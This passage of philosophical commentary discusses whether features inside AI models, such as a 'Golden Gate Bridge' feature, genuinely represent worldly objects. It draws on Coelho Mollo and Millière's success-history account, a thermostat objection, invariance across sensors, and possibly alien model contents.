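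Adding a camera or a body to a model is not enough to make its features represent things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with image inputs may represent only patterns of pixels, and that a text-trained model gains no new content when a separate system turns its commands into a robot's movements. On their account, an internal state must have a history of helping the system succeed by carrying information about the world. So a robot's success with cups would not be evidence that its bridge feature is about a bridge. Learning to drive across the bridge would be more relevant, if the feature contributed to the driving.

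In a comment on their summary, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as thermostats, until they work. Selection for success might then give content to almost any well-adjusted device. Invariance could help answer this objection. If a controller relies on one sensor, it is hard to tell whether its state is about the temperature of the room or of the sensor. A state is more plausibly about an object if it guides successful action and stays the same when different sensors and cues indicate that object.

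A feature with this history might still not represent exactly what its label describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly "alien" contents because their training differs so much from human learning. A model could track something that matters for prediction or reward but matches no human concept. Testers choose their items using human categories, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "other bridges". A feature could pass because its own category matches the human one on all those items, even if the two categories differ on an item that no tester thought to include.
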